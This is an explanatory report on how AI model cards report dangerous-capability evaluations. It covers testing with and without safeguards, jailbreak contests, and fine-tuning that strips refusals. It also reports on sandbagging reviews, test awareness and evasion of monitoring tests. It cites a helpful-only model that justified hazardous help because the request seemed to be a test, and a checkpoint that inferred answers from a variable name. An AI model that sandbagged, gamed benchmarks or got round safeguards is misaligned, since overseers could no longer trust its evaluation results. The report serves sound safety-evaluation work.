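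### Versions, safeguards and elicitation in STREAM

STREAM has three criteria on the tested model. One requires a card to state which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had its full safeguards or a reduced set. If none was identical, full credit also requires an estimate of how far their capabilities differ from the released model's. No established method exists for making this estimate. McCaslin and colleagues accept a comparison on a test that isn't saturated, an account of differences in training, or even a brief description in words.

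That last option is too generous. Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert red-teaming, its uplift trials and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It did not compare that version directly with the final model, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar". The statement is candid and may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it. Running both versions on one harmless biology test would have given readers a measured comparison.

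The criterion on safeguards requires a card to list the safeguards active in each test and state whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit, the card must also indicate how hard they tried or explain why they didn't, and give some idea of the number of refusals wherever refusals affected a result. In the sample text, an imaginary red team spends 240 person-hours on 89 techniques for defeating refusals, content filters and "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. It then spends 12 more hours on one test that the model often refused. These figures are useful, but they measure effort rather than success. A card should also report how many refusals remained at the end, because each may conceal a correct answer.

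The criterion on elicitation requires "sufficient detail". At minimum, a card must list how the testers prompted the model, how they generated and selected answers, and which tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning they used. Full credit also requires the data behind any fine-tuning, the process for designing prompts (with examples if possible), the limits on time and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. The detail is sufficient if outsiders can judge whether the testers followed good practice and whether they gave the model as much help as a realistic attacker could. "We used custom fine-tuning" is not enough, because training on thousands of solved laboratory problems could have a very different effect from training on ordinary conversation.

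In STREAM's sample, each answer may run to 16,384 tokens, twice the limit in the released product, and may take 120 seconds instead of 30. From these figures, a reader can see that the testers gave the model more room than ordinary users get, but can also object that two minutes is very little for an attacker willing to wait overnight. Such details are worth the space because the effects can be large. STREAM cites research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

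### Results before and after safeguards

A card can receive full marks under STREAM with results from only one level of safeguards if it explains why. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate the harm an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting past the refusals, while results with safeguards show how the released product responds to requests for dangerous help.

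Their survey dates from March 2025, when few cards had both. Of the six developers reviewed, only OpenAI gave a detailed comparison, in its card for o1. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 with safeguards and wrote that refusals had become more frequent, but gave no rate. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without defining the term or reporting results after safeguards. Meta published a single sentence on weapons tests of Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it meant. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind. Outside evaluators, including METR, mostly tested the models as released, possibly because they couldn't get access to other versions.

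Bowen and colleagues had the same problem when they tested four models, so they looked for a way to estimate capability despite the safeguards. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone cause harm. The questions look innocuous enough that the released models almost never refused them, so the scores give a lower bound on the knowledge the models would show without safeguards. To test the safeguards, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

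GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70 and 75 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 55 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10 to 15 per cent. If a score above 60 per cent counts as dangerous, GPT-4o had a dangerous score and often complied, o1 had a dangerous score but rarely complied, and the other two scored below the threshold and rarely complied.

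| Capability without safeguards | Behaviour with safeguards | Consequence, according to Bowen and colleagues | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Low | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives | None |
| High | Refuses | Possibly safe as an online service, if the developer protects the weights and restricts fine-tuning | o1 |
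| High | Often complies | Not safe to deploy in any form without stronger safeguards | GPT-4o |

A single score cannot separate these cases. o1 and GPT-4o look the same if a card reports only capability, although o1 usually refused dangerous requests and GPT-4o complied with half. If the card reports only refusals, o1 looks like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although someone who stole the model would gain more dangerous knowledge from o1. A low score on openly dangerous questions is also ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the knowledge or refused to answer.

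The placements are rough. With only 39 requests, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-4o's compliance runs from about 34 to 66 per cent, and for a model that complied with five requests it runs from about 2 to 23 per cent. GPT-4o clearly differed from the rest, but the test is too small to rank the other three. The 60 per cent threshold was only an illustration. At 80 per cent, every model would count as low in capability and GPT-4o would move to the empty row. "Refuses" here means that a model usually declined a plain request, which does not show how it would respond to a skilled attacker.

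For this reason Bowen and colleagues want developers to also report how easily someone can defeat the safeguards. They would require developers to disclose a model's capabilities before and after safeguards to approved government bodies, and to give government safety agencies access to versions without safeguards. The public could receive less, but developers would at least report whether the model had crossed each threshold. A government institute could summarise the confidential results for the card.

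### Objections to reporting both

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety: either the model can't do serious harm even without safeguards, so its refusals don't matter, or its safeguards are reliable, so its capabilities don't matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that test results also help people plan. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards are likely to work on its successor, and capability results show how much harm a model could do if its safeguards fail. This reply has grown stronger since 2025. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known types of biological or chemical weapons, so its case for safety depends on safeguards, which it does not consider perfect.

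Testing everything twice would take a lot of work, especially in the weeks before a launch, but a developer can often avoid it. Anthropic ran its automated tests on novel biological weapons only on the final Mythos 5, because refusals did not lower the scores. A card can justify a single run this way if it reports that the model answered every question. A second run is worthwhile where the model refuses.

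A helpful-only model is dangerous if stolen, because the thief would have no refusals to overcome. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strict security and limited access. This is reasonable for a large developer that already has to protect its weights, but less convincing for government agencies and outside testers, because each additional copy is another target. Testing through the developer's own servers would reduce that risk.

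Some developers train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have no helpful-only version and would have to make one. An experiment by Bowen and colleagues suggests that this can be easy. They fine-tuned five of Meta's openly available Llama 3 models on a small dataset that included 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. The models refused between 46 and 84 per cent of the 39 chemistry requests before the fine-tuning, and between 3 and 21 per cent afterwards. Their scores on the multiple-choice questions changed by no more than two percentage points. For open models, the experiment also weakens any safety case that relies on refusals, because users can remove them just as easily.

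Removing refusals can still make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI card in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards would have underestimated the danger. When both versions answer the questions, the higher score better indicates what an attacker could obtain.

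### One model, two products

The June 2026 card is a good test of these principles because it covers two products built on one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on cyber and biology requests, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. It chose which product to test based on the question each test was meant to answer, and labelled its choices. The table shows why these labels are essential.

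| Result | What Anthropic or its partners tested | Whom the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off | Trusted partners, or anyone who steals the weights |
| Strength of cyber safeguards | Fable 5 in some tests, a modified Opus 4.8 in others | Fable 5 users, directly or by analogy |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | An earlier helpful-only version | Users of neither product directly |
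| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | The final Mythos 5 | Users of Mythos 5 |
| Responses to harmful requests in general | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 separately | Users of each product |

Readers would greatly overestimate what Fable 5's users can do if they applied the cyber scores to that model. They would also underestimate the danger from a theft if they assumed that Mythos 5 had Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic warns that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The scores without safeguards therefore matter even to people who only ever see Fable 5.

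The card contains no cyber capability scores for Fable 5. Anthropic reasons that its classifiers consistently intervene, so the model performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. A card that relies on classifiers should also report how much of the task the model had completed when they flagged it.

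The equivalence also fails if an attacker finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. UK AISI found one within hours that worked on single questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to do several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete one. A public contest tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. In about 100,000 attempts, contestants had two successes on individual tasks and found no jailbreak that worked across all tasks. Fable 5 was tested in a private contest with 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

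A card must also say which model its alignment results describe. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. This is plausible for most conversations, but some of Fable 5's answers come from Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's overall behaviour is a mixture of the underlying model's and Opus 4.8's.

Even the name "Fable 5" covers more than one configuration. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request. The main programming interface blocks the request by default, so a tester who counted blocks as failures would record a lower score there than in an app. The September 2026 card for Anthropic's next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raises the same need for labels, as its summary names only Mythos 5.1 when it compares cyber scores with those of Claude Opus 5.

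Safeguards can also change after release. The original June card announced that Fable 5 would covertly become less useful for developing rival frontier models, through methods such as altering the user's prompt. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objected that users would never know whether someone was quietly altering their requests. Hidden safeguards would also have harmed evaluation, because an outsider testing Fable 5 on AI research might have unknowingly measured the weakened version. Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog. Every card should have a changelog so that readers can match a test to the safeguards in force at the time.

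### When testers fail to bring out an ability

Even careful testers may fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, a problem known as under-elicitation. After release, attackers have months to find better methods, and new tools built for other purposes will help them. Developers can't prove that they found the best method, but they can use the card to report experiments that reduce the uncertainty.

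The simplest check is to run the test with a public scaffold, meaning freely available software for running the model, as well as the developer's own. Outsiders can then compare the result from the public scaffold with other models' results and see how much the developer's efforts added. If the developer's own software does worse, the developer has probably made a mistake. For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the software provided with the benchmark, and also tried a version that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. The average rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 of 16 possible steps towards a full attack. Stopping early was evidently not a major limit, though better tools might still have raised the score.

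Fine-tuning is a more demanding check. On tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, Mythos 5 at first scored below the older Mythos Preview. Its results approached those of Mythos Preview when Anthropic optimised the prompts automatically or fine-tuned Mythos 5 on successful attempts, so at least part of the gap had come from elicitation. Mythos Preview was tested without this extra help, and its results might have risen with it. A card that ranks models should compare results obtained with the same elicitation methods.

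Cards should also show how the score changes with more attempts. If each attempt at a task has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time on every task would solve about 64 per cent of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, and about 92 per cent in 50 attempts. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others has the same 5 per cent average, but more attempts would not help it. The danger is very different in the two cases, so developers should measure how the share of tasks solved changes with the number of attempts instead of calculating it from the average.

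How far along the curve readers should look depends on the threat. Someone attacking software can often see at once whether an attempt worked, and can let the model try hundreds of times. In a laboratory, a failed attempt may waste weeks and expensive materials. Cards should treat computing budgets the same way. UK AISI thought higher token limits would probably have improved Mythos 5's results on AISI's simulated network attacks. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, the card should present it as a lower bound.

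### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Better prompts and more attempts may not help if a model is sandbagging, which means recognising a test and deliberately scoring low, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions. Sandbagging would be most serious in dangerous-capability evaluations, where a falsely low score could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. Recognising a test can also raise a score. Anthropic found that a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes justified helping with a hazardous request partly on the grounds that the request seemed to be a test.

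Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company checked for possible sandbagging by reviewing transcripts, the full records of test runs. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors, low helpfulness, any sign that the tested model had considered these, and anything else unusual.

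Such a review can catch a model that writes down its intention to underperform, as well as ordinary problems that a table of scores would hide, such as half-hearted answers. It is much weaker against a model that underperforms without showing it in its written reasoning. A deliberate error may look like a genuine mistake, particularly to a grader that can't solve the problem itself. Finding no visible sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts would therefore be only indirect evidence of what the model could do.

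The June 2026 card gives more detail about a similar review. Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts, 1,700 from biological tests of the helpful-only version, 500 from cyber tasks and 240 from AI research tasks. Claude Mythos Preview graded them, and a researcher examined the nine that scored above a low cut-off. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a serious effort. In two, it wrote that it would not pursue part of a hazardous task too hard. The ninth involved a decision not to game a benchmark.

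Anthropic concluded that the final model showed no concerning sandbagging, and that the helpful-only model's hesitation added some uncertainty but probably had little effect on the results. The evidence supports a cautious version of this conclusion, since nine cases in 2,440 is a low rate and the hesitation did not visibly make the answers worse. But people checked only the transcripts that an automated grader had flagged, so the rate leaves out any cases the grader missed. Anthropic also acknowledges that none of the reviewed evaluations was critical to its conclusions about the model's capabilities. A review would be more informative if it covered the tests that the release decision depended on, and if people also read a random sample of the transcripts the grader had not flagged.

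Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic used two measures based on Mythos 5's internal activity and one based on follow-up ratings. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly, so a card that presented one of them as the rate of test awareness would be misleading. In a separate experiment on 200 scenarios, researchers tried suppressing three internal signals associated with awareness. For one of the signals, this clearly made the model mention being tested less often and behave somewhat worse, which suggests that awareness had made its conduct look better. The experiment measured behaviour rather than skill, so readers can't use it to work out how far to adjust a biology or cyber score. For that, a developer would have to suppress the same signals during the capability tests and report whether the scores rose.

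## How does a card get from test scores to a conclusion about risk?

A developer has to make four inferences to get from a test score to a release decision. It infers from the score whether the model has a capability, from the capability how much an attacker would gain, from that gain whether the model has reached a threshold, and from the strength of its safeguards whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each inference needs an assumption that the score can't justify, and the card should state that assumption so that readers can dispute it. The table takes its examples from the biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the most capable model the company had broadly released.

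| Inference | Assumption to state | Example from the Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | The score reflects skill, not refusals, guesses or memorised answers | OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit |
| From capability to threat | Attackers lack this skill, and good test answers mean useful help in practice | OpenAI hypothesises that laboratory skill is a main obstacle, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing |
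| From threat to threshold | The cut-off on the test matches the wording of the threshold | The cut-offs come from experts' scores, but the threshold concerns "meaningful assistance" to novices |
| From threshold to acceptable risk | The safeguards would stop the attackers in the threat model | OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about one answer slipping through |

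A model can pass an expert cut-off without meeting a threshold about what novices can do with its help. It may troubleshoot as well as an expert, but a novice still has to ask it the right question and notice when the answer is wrong. Question-and-answer tests can't measure whether novices manage this.

Doubts about the inferences also add up. If the possible errors are independent, a developer that is 90 per cent sure of each of the four inferences should be only about 66 per cent sure that all of them hold.

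### Why failing a test can prove more than passing it

In STREAM's sample texts, an imaginary developer treats a score below 60 per cent on a multiple-choice laboratory test as strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. Science and engineering undergraduates score 60 per cent on the test, and answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores lower than the students is therefore very unlikely to be able to help with that work. A score above 60 per cent is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further testing.

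Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where the asymmetry comes from. Let a be the chance that a model with the dangerous capability passes the test, and b the chance that a model without it passes. If the developer starts by putting the chance of the capability at 30 per cent, a pass should change that to

0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

and a failure should change it to

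0.3(1 − a) / (0.3(1 − a) + 0.7(1 − b))

The table applies these formulas to three invented tests.

| Test | a | b | Chance of the capability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 60% | 41% | 2% |
| Saturated | 98% | 95% | 31% | 15% |
| Hard and realistic | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

A model that fails the easy test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but a pass raises the estimated probability that it has the capability only from 30 to 41 per cent. When nearly every model passes, a pass is almost no evidence of the capability. Passing a hard, realistic test is close to proof that a model has the capability, but failing it is weak evidence of safety, because many capable models would fail.

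Ruling out a capability also requires that a model with that capability would almost certainly have passed the test. Refusals, sandbagging and faulty tests can all make a capable model fail. One test that OpenAI retired with the Astra card gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without telling it that exactly one would. Astra and a helpful-only version both scored 0 per cent, against a cut-off of 30 per cent. Picking one protein at random would have scored 20 per cent on average, so the zero probably reflects how the model approached the task as well as its knowledge. OpenAI also found that some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable whose name included "single_true".

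STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a criterion for this reasoning. At minimum, a card must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. If the test was not central to the safety assessment, the card must say so. For full credit, the developer must also give and justify the score ranges that would count as such evidence, disclose whether it chose them before running the test, and note any differences from the test designers' interpretation. The timing matters because a developer that has already seen the score can find a reason to set the cut-off just above it.

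### What would have changed the conclusion?

Most risk conclusions draw on several tests, which may disagree. STREAM's last category therefore has five criteria on the overall conclusion, and a developer may answer them once for all its tests. The card must state the conclusion and how it affected what the developer did. For full credit, it must also explain how much each test contributed and describe any other important evidence. In the sample text, an uplift study is the primary evidence, red-teaming is important, and a multiple-choice benchmark is supporting. A reader who doubts the benchmark can see that the conclusion would hold without it.

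The card must also state what results would have significantly changed the conclusion and, for full credit, whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand, either in public or with a credible third party. The sample developer would have moved its model to a higher risk tier if the model met at least three of five conditions:

- scores above the experts' average on two or more benchmarks
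- a rise of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success
- testers getting past the safeguards at least 40 per cent of the time
- a "major" increase in threat in four or more internal scenarios
- a majority of an expert panel calling for stronger safeguards

This rule is clear but not obviously good, because a model that raised novices' success by 60 points and met only one other condition would stay in the lower tier. Outsiders can raise this objection only because the developer wrote the rule down.

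McCaslin and colleagues also say that a card must include a forecast of how performance might improve over the next three to six months and, for a model with open weights, over the next 12 to 24 months as well. Users often find better ways to run a model after its release, so a model just below a threshold may cross it without any change to its weights. Full credit also requires a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach a threshold. This gives governments and companies time to prepare and gives readers a claim they can check later.

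The remaining criteria concern the people who interpreted the results. The card must state how long they had to do this before the release, because safety teams had only hours or days in some past releases. It must also report notable disagreements or state that there were none. In the sample text, three of eight safety staff dissent from a "medium" rating, an outside panel backs the majority by two to one, and the company's leaders add extra monitoring. A reader who saw only the word "medium" would not know how close the decision was. The requirement to report disagreement is probably the hardest to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a team that reports none had none.

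### Treating a model as dangerous to be safe

When models pass all the easy tests, a developer can no longer rule out a capability with a low score. One response is to apply safeguards as if the model had the capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that the model had reached it.

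Part of the evidence was a controlled trial in which Anthropic measured how much AI helped people with acquiring and planning a biological weapon. Such a trial resembles the threat more closely than a benchmark does, but someone still has to judge how large an effect would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues considered such trials valuable but warned that they may be less so if outsiders cannot scrutinise the method. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as able to give the kind of help it could not rule out for Opus 4.

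OpenAI used similar reasoning for Astra's biological capabilities in September 2026. It ran four tests related to its "High" threshold and compared the results with experts' scores.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
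| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above the cut-off, so as a precaution OpenAI treated Astra as High. It believes two of those three tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. It adds that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra passes the cut-off only after the adjustment, which counts its 16 refusals as correct answers. This is generous to the model, but the result doesn't depend on counting all 16 as correct. Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86 per cent, and would have reached 80 per cent on the full test by getting 10 of the 16 refused questions right.

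Astra's low score on ProtocolQA can't rule out help for novices, because the cut-off is the 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates. A model could score well below that and still know far more than a novice. STREAM's sample cut-off can support a rule-out because it comes from novices.

Precaution makes sense when missing a real danger would be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, but it means readers can no longer tell from the label what the developer knows. In the Astra card, "High" in biology means that OpenAI could not rule out the capability, while "Critical" in cybersecurity means that OpenAI believes the model has it. A card should distinguish these two claims wherever it gives a rating, including in its summary.

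### Do benchmark scores predict help in a laboratory?

Precautionary ratings in biology are based on the assumption that a model with high scores would help a novice do real laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and an introduction to AI models, but no protocols or technical help.

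The study's main test was a sequence of three tasks that served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling specified pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance alone could easily produce a difference this small.

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. Those two belong to the same families as two of OpenAI's four tests for Astra. The models' safety classifiers were off. High scores on such tests therefore did not mean that most novices could finish the work with the models' help.

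Records of the participants' conversations suggest some reasons. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. A novice may not recognise such errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though troubleshooting often depends on what a sample looks like. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows better how to handle cells and equipment.

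However, the models may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including a preliminary pipetting exercise. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

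So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial with these results would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial makes very large gains for novices unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller gains that a security agency would care about.

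The trial also bears on Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, which was one of the models participants could use. The result doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because Anthropic's own trial covered planning and acquisition, while Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested what people could do with them. But it does suggest that developers should not present a high benchmark score in a model card as evidence that a model helps with laboratory work unless they have tested that link.

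The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half the participants without AI managed it, which casts doubt on a common part of the threat model. If beginners can learn a skill from videos, a model that teaches it adds less to the danger than a developer might assume.

The findings are already dated, because most of the models came from the first half of 2025 and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised systems make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, the task their participants struggled with most. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026, so a developer that cites this one to reassure readers about a current model is relying on evidence about much weaker systems.

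### Asking the staff

Automated AI research is even harder to test than laboratory biology, because the real task takes months and has no answer key. According to METR, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff when it concluded in February 2026 that the model was below its threshold for this capability. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and argued from this that the risk of the model automating any kind of research and development was very low.

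Anthropic had already listed a survey on internal use of the model among the autonomy evaluations in its card for Claude Opus 4.5, but more depended on the survey for Opus 4.6. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes one of the test results that the survey had to outweigh. With an experimental setup, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times as fast, well above the 300-fold improvement that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work.

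Critics objected more to the process than to the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but thought that the system for making such decisions had "broken down" and that other developers' systems were worse. In the second part of the review, thezvi doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. The LessWrong version of the review argues that if a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that better tests were needed.

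Passing easy tests proves little, so Anthropic didn't have to conclude that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, but it could no longer use those tests to rule the capability out. With Opus 4, the same problem had led Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards. This time it relied on its employees' judgement to place the model below the threshold, and promised a separate report on sabotage. A card should explain why a developer treats two such cases differently.

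Staff surveys have some value, because people who use a model every day on real research see failures that no benchmark would catch. But 16 people are a small sample. If 17 per cent of all research staff thought the model could do an entry-level job, a random sample of 16 would have a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. Employees also have a conflict of interest, whatever the sample size, because they know their answers may delay their company's product. A card that relies on a survey should give the exact questions, how the company chose the respondents, the spread of their answers, and how many contrary answers would have changed the conclusion. Ideally, some respondents would come from outside the company.

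Even a perfect survey would have shown only whether the model could replace a junior researcher. METR mainly criticized the next step, inferring threat from capability, because AI might greatly speed up research before it can replace anyone.

### Attacking real software

Saturation is easier to overcome in cybersecurity, because testers can safely let a model attack copies of real software. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert views and preliminary tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

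A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" means strongly defended.

By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to concluding, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold. Benchmarks contributed less to this conclusion than their scores might suggest. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but the browser flaws in that test were old enough that its training data could have included them. OpenAI reports in the card that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. Remembering a published flaw is dangerous to people with outdated software, but the threshold describes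 the ability to find unknown flaws.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence came from tests against a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took 12 more hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

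These tests are hard and realistic, so success nearly proves that the model can do such things at least sometimes. The weaker 29-hour result also shows why a card should describe the target's defences. If OpenAI had stopped there, readers might have mistaken an attack on an incomplete build for an attack on the real product.

OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold doesn't define "many" systems and two successes don't obviously qualify. Results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, were mixed. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

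Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, or Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's tests. A card should explain such a difference, because it affects how far readers can generalise from the two successful attacks. OpenAI is withholding the products' names and configurations while their makers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't yet settle the question. Even so, the Critical rating looks reasonable, because Astra had already at least twice done much of what the threshold describes, and rating the model too high would mainly lead to unnecessary safeguards.

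OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical. It concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since an attacker can keep trying, OpenAI also relies on classifiers, monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber functions. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, which it then worked to block.

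This is substantial evidence that misuse has become harder. It does not show how much risk remains, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much would be too much. The company also acknowledges that its monitor for unauthorised actions by the model may miss some, or step in only after the harm has occurred. Its leaders had to decide whether that was good enough. They had a recommendation from an internal safety group and a confidential report containing details the public card leaves out.

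## How should results be explained to readers?

OpenAI's leaders could consult a confidential report when they approved Astra's release. Everyone else has to rely on the public card, and even an accurate card can leave readers with a false impression. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti examined what developers include in their cards and what they leave out. They compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist they had helped to design.

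### How three cards from 2025 scored

Reed and colleagues judged whether each chemical and biological benchmark in the three reports met each applicable criterion fully, partly or not at all. For most tests, two of them worked separately and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They had less time for the Gemini report, so only one of them made the first assessment. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and invited objections. This procedure should catch careless mistakes, but the graders were applying their own standard, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

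STREAM has 28 criteria, but the paper gives the total as 23, probably because it counts each set of alternatives once. The three criteria for human markers and the three for automated markers would then count as three in total. The three for human baselines and the two for tests without a baseline would also count as three.

| Report | Test | Criteria that apply | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
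| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 20 | 11 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Selection from LAB-Bench | 23 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test, and a test of weapons-related knowledge | 19 | 5 on each |

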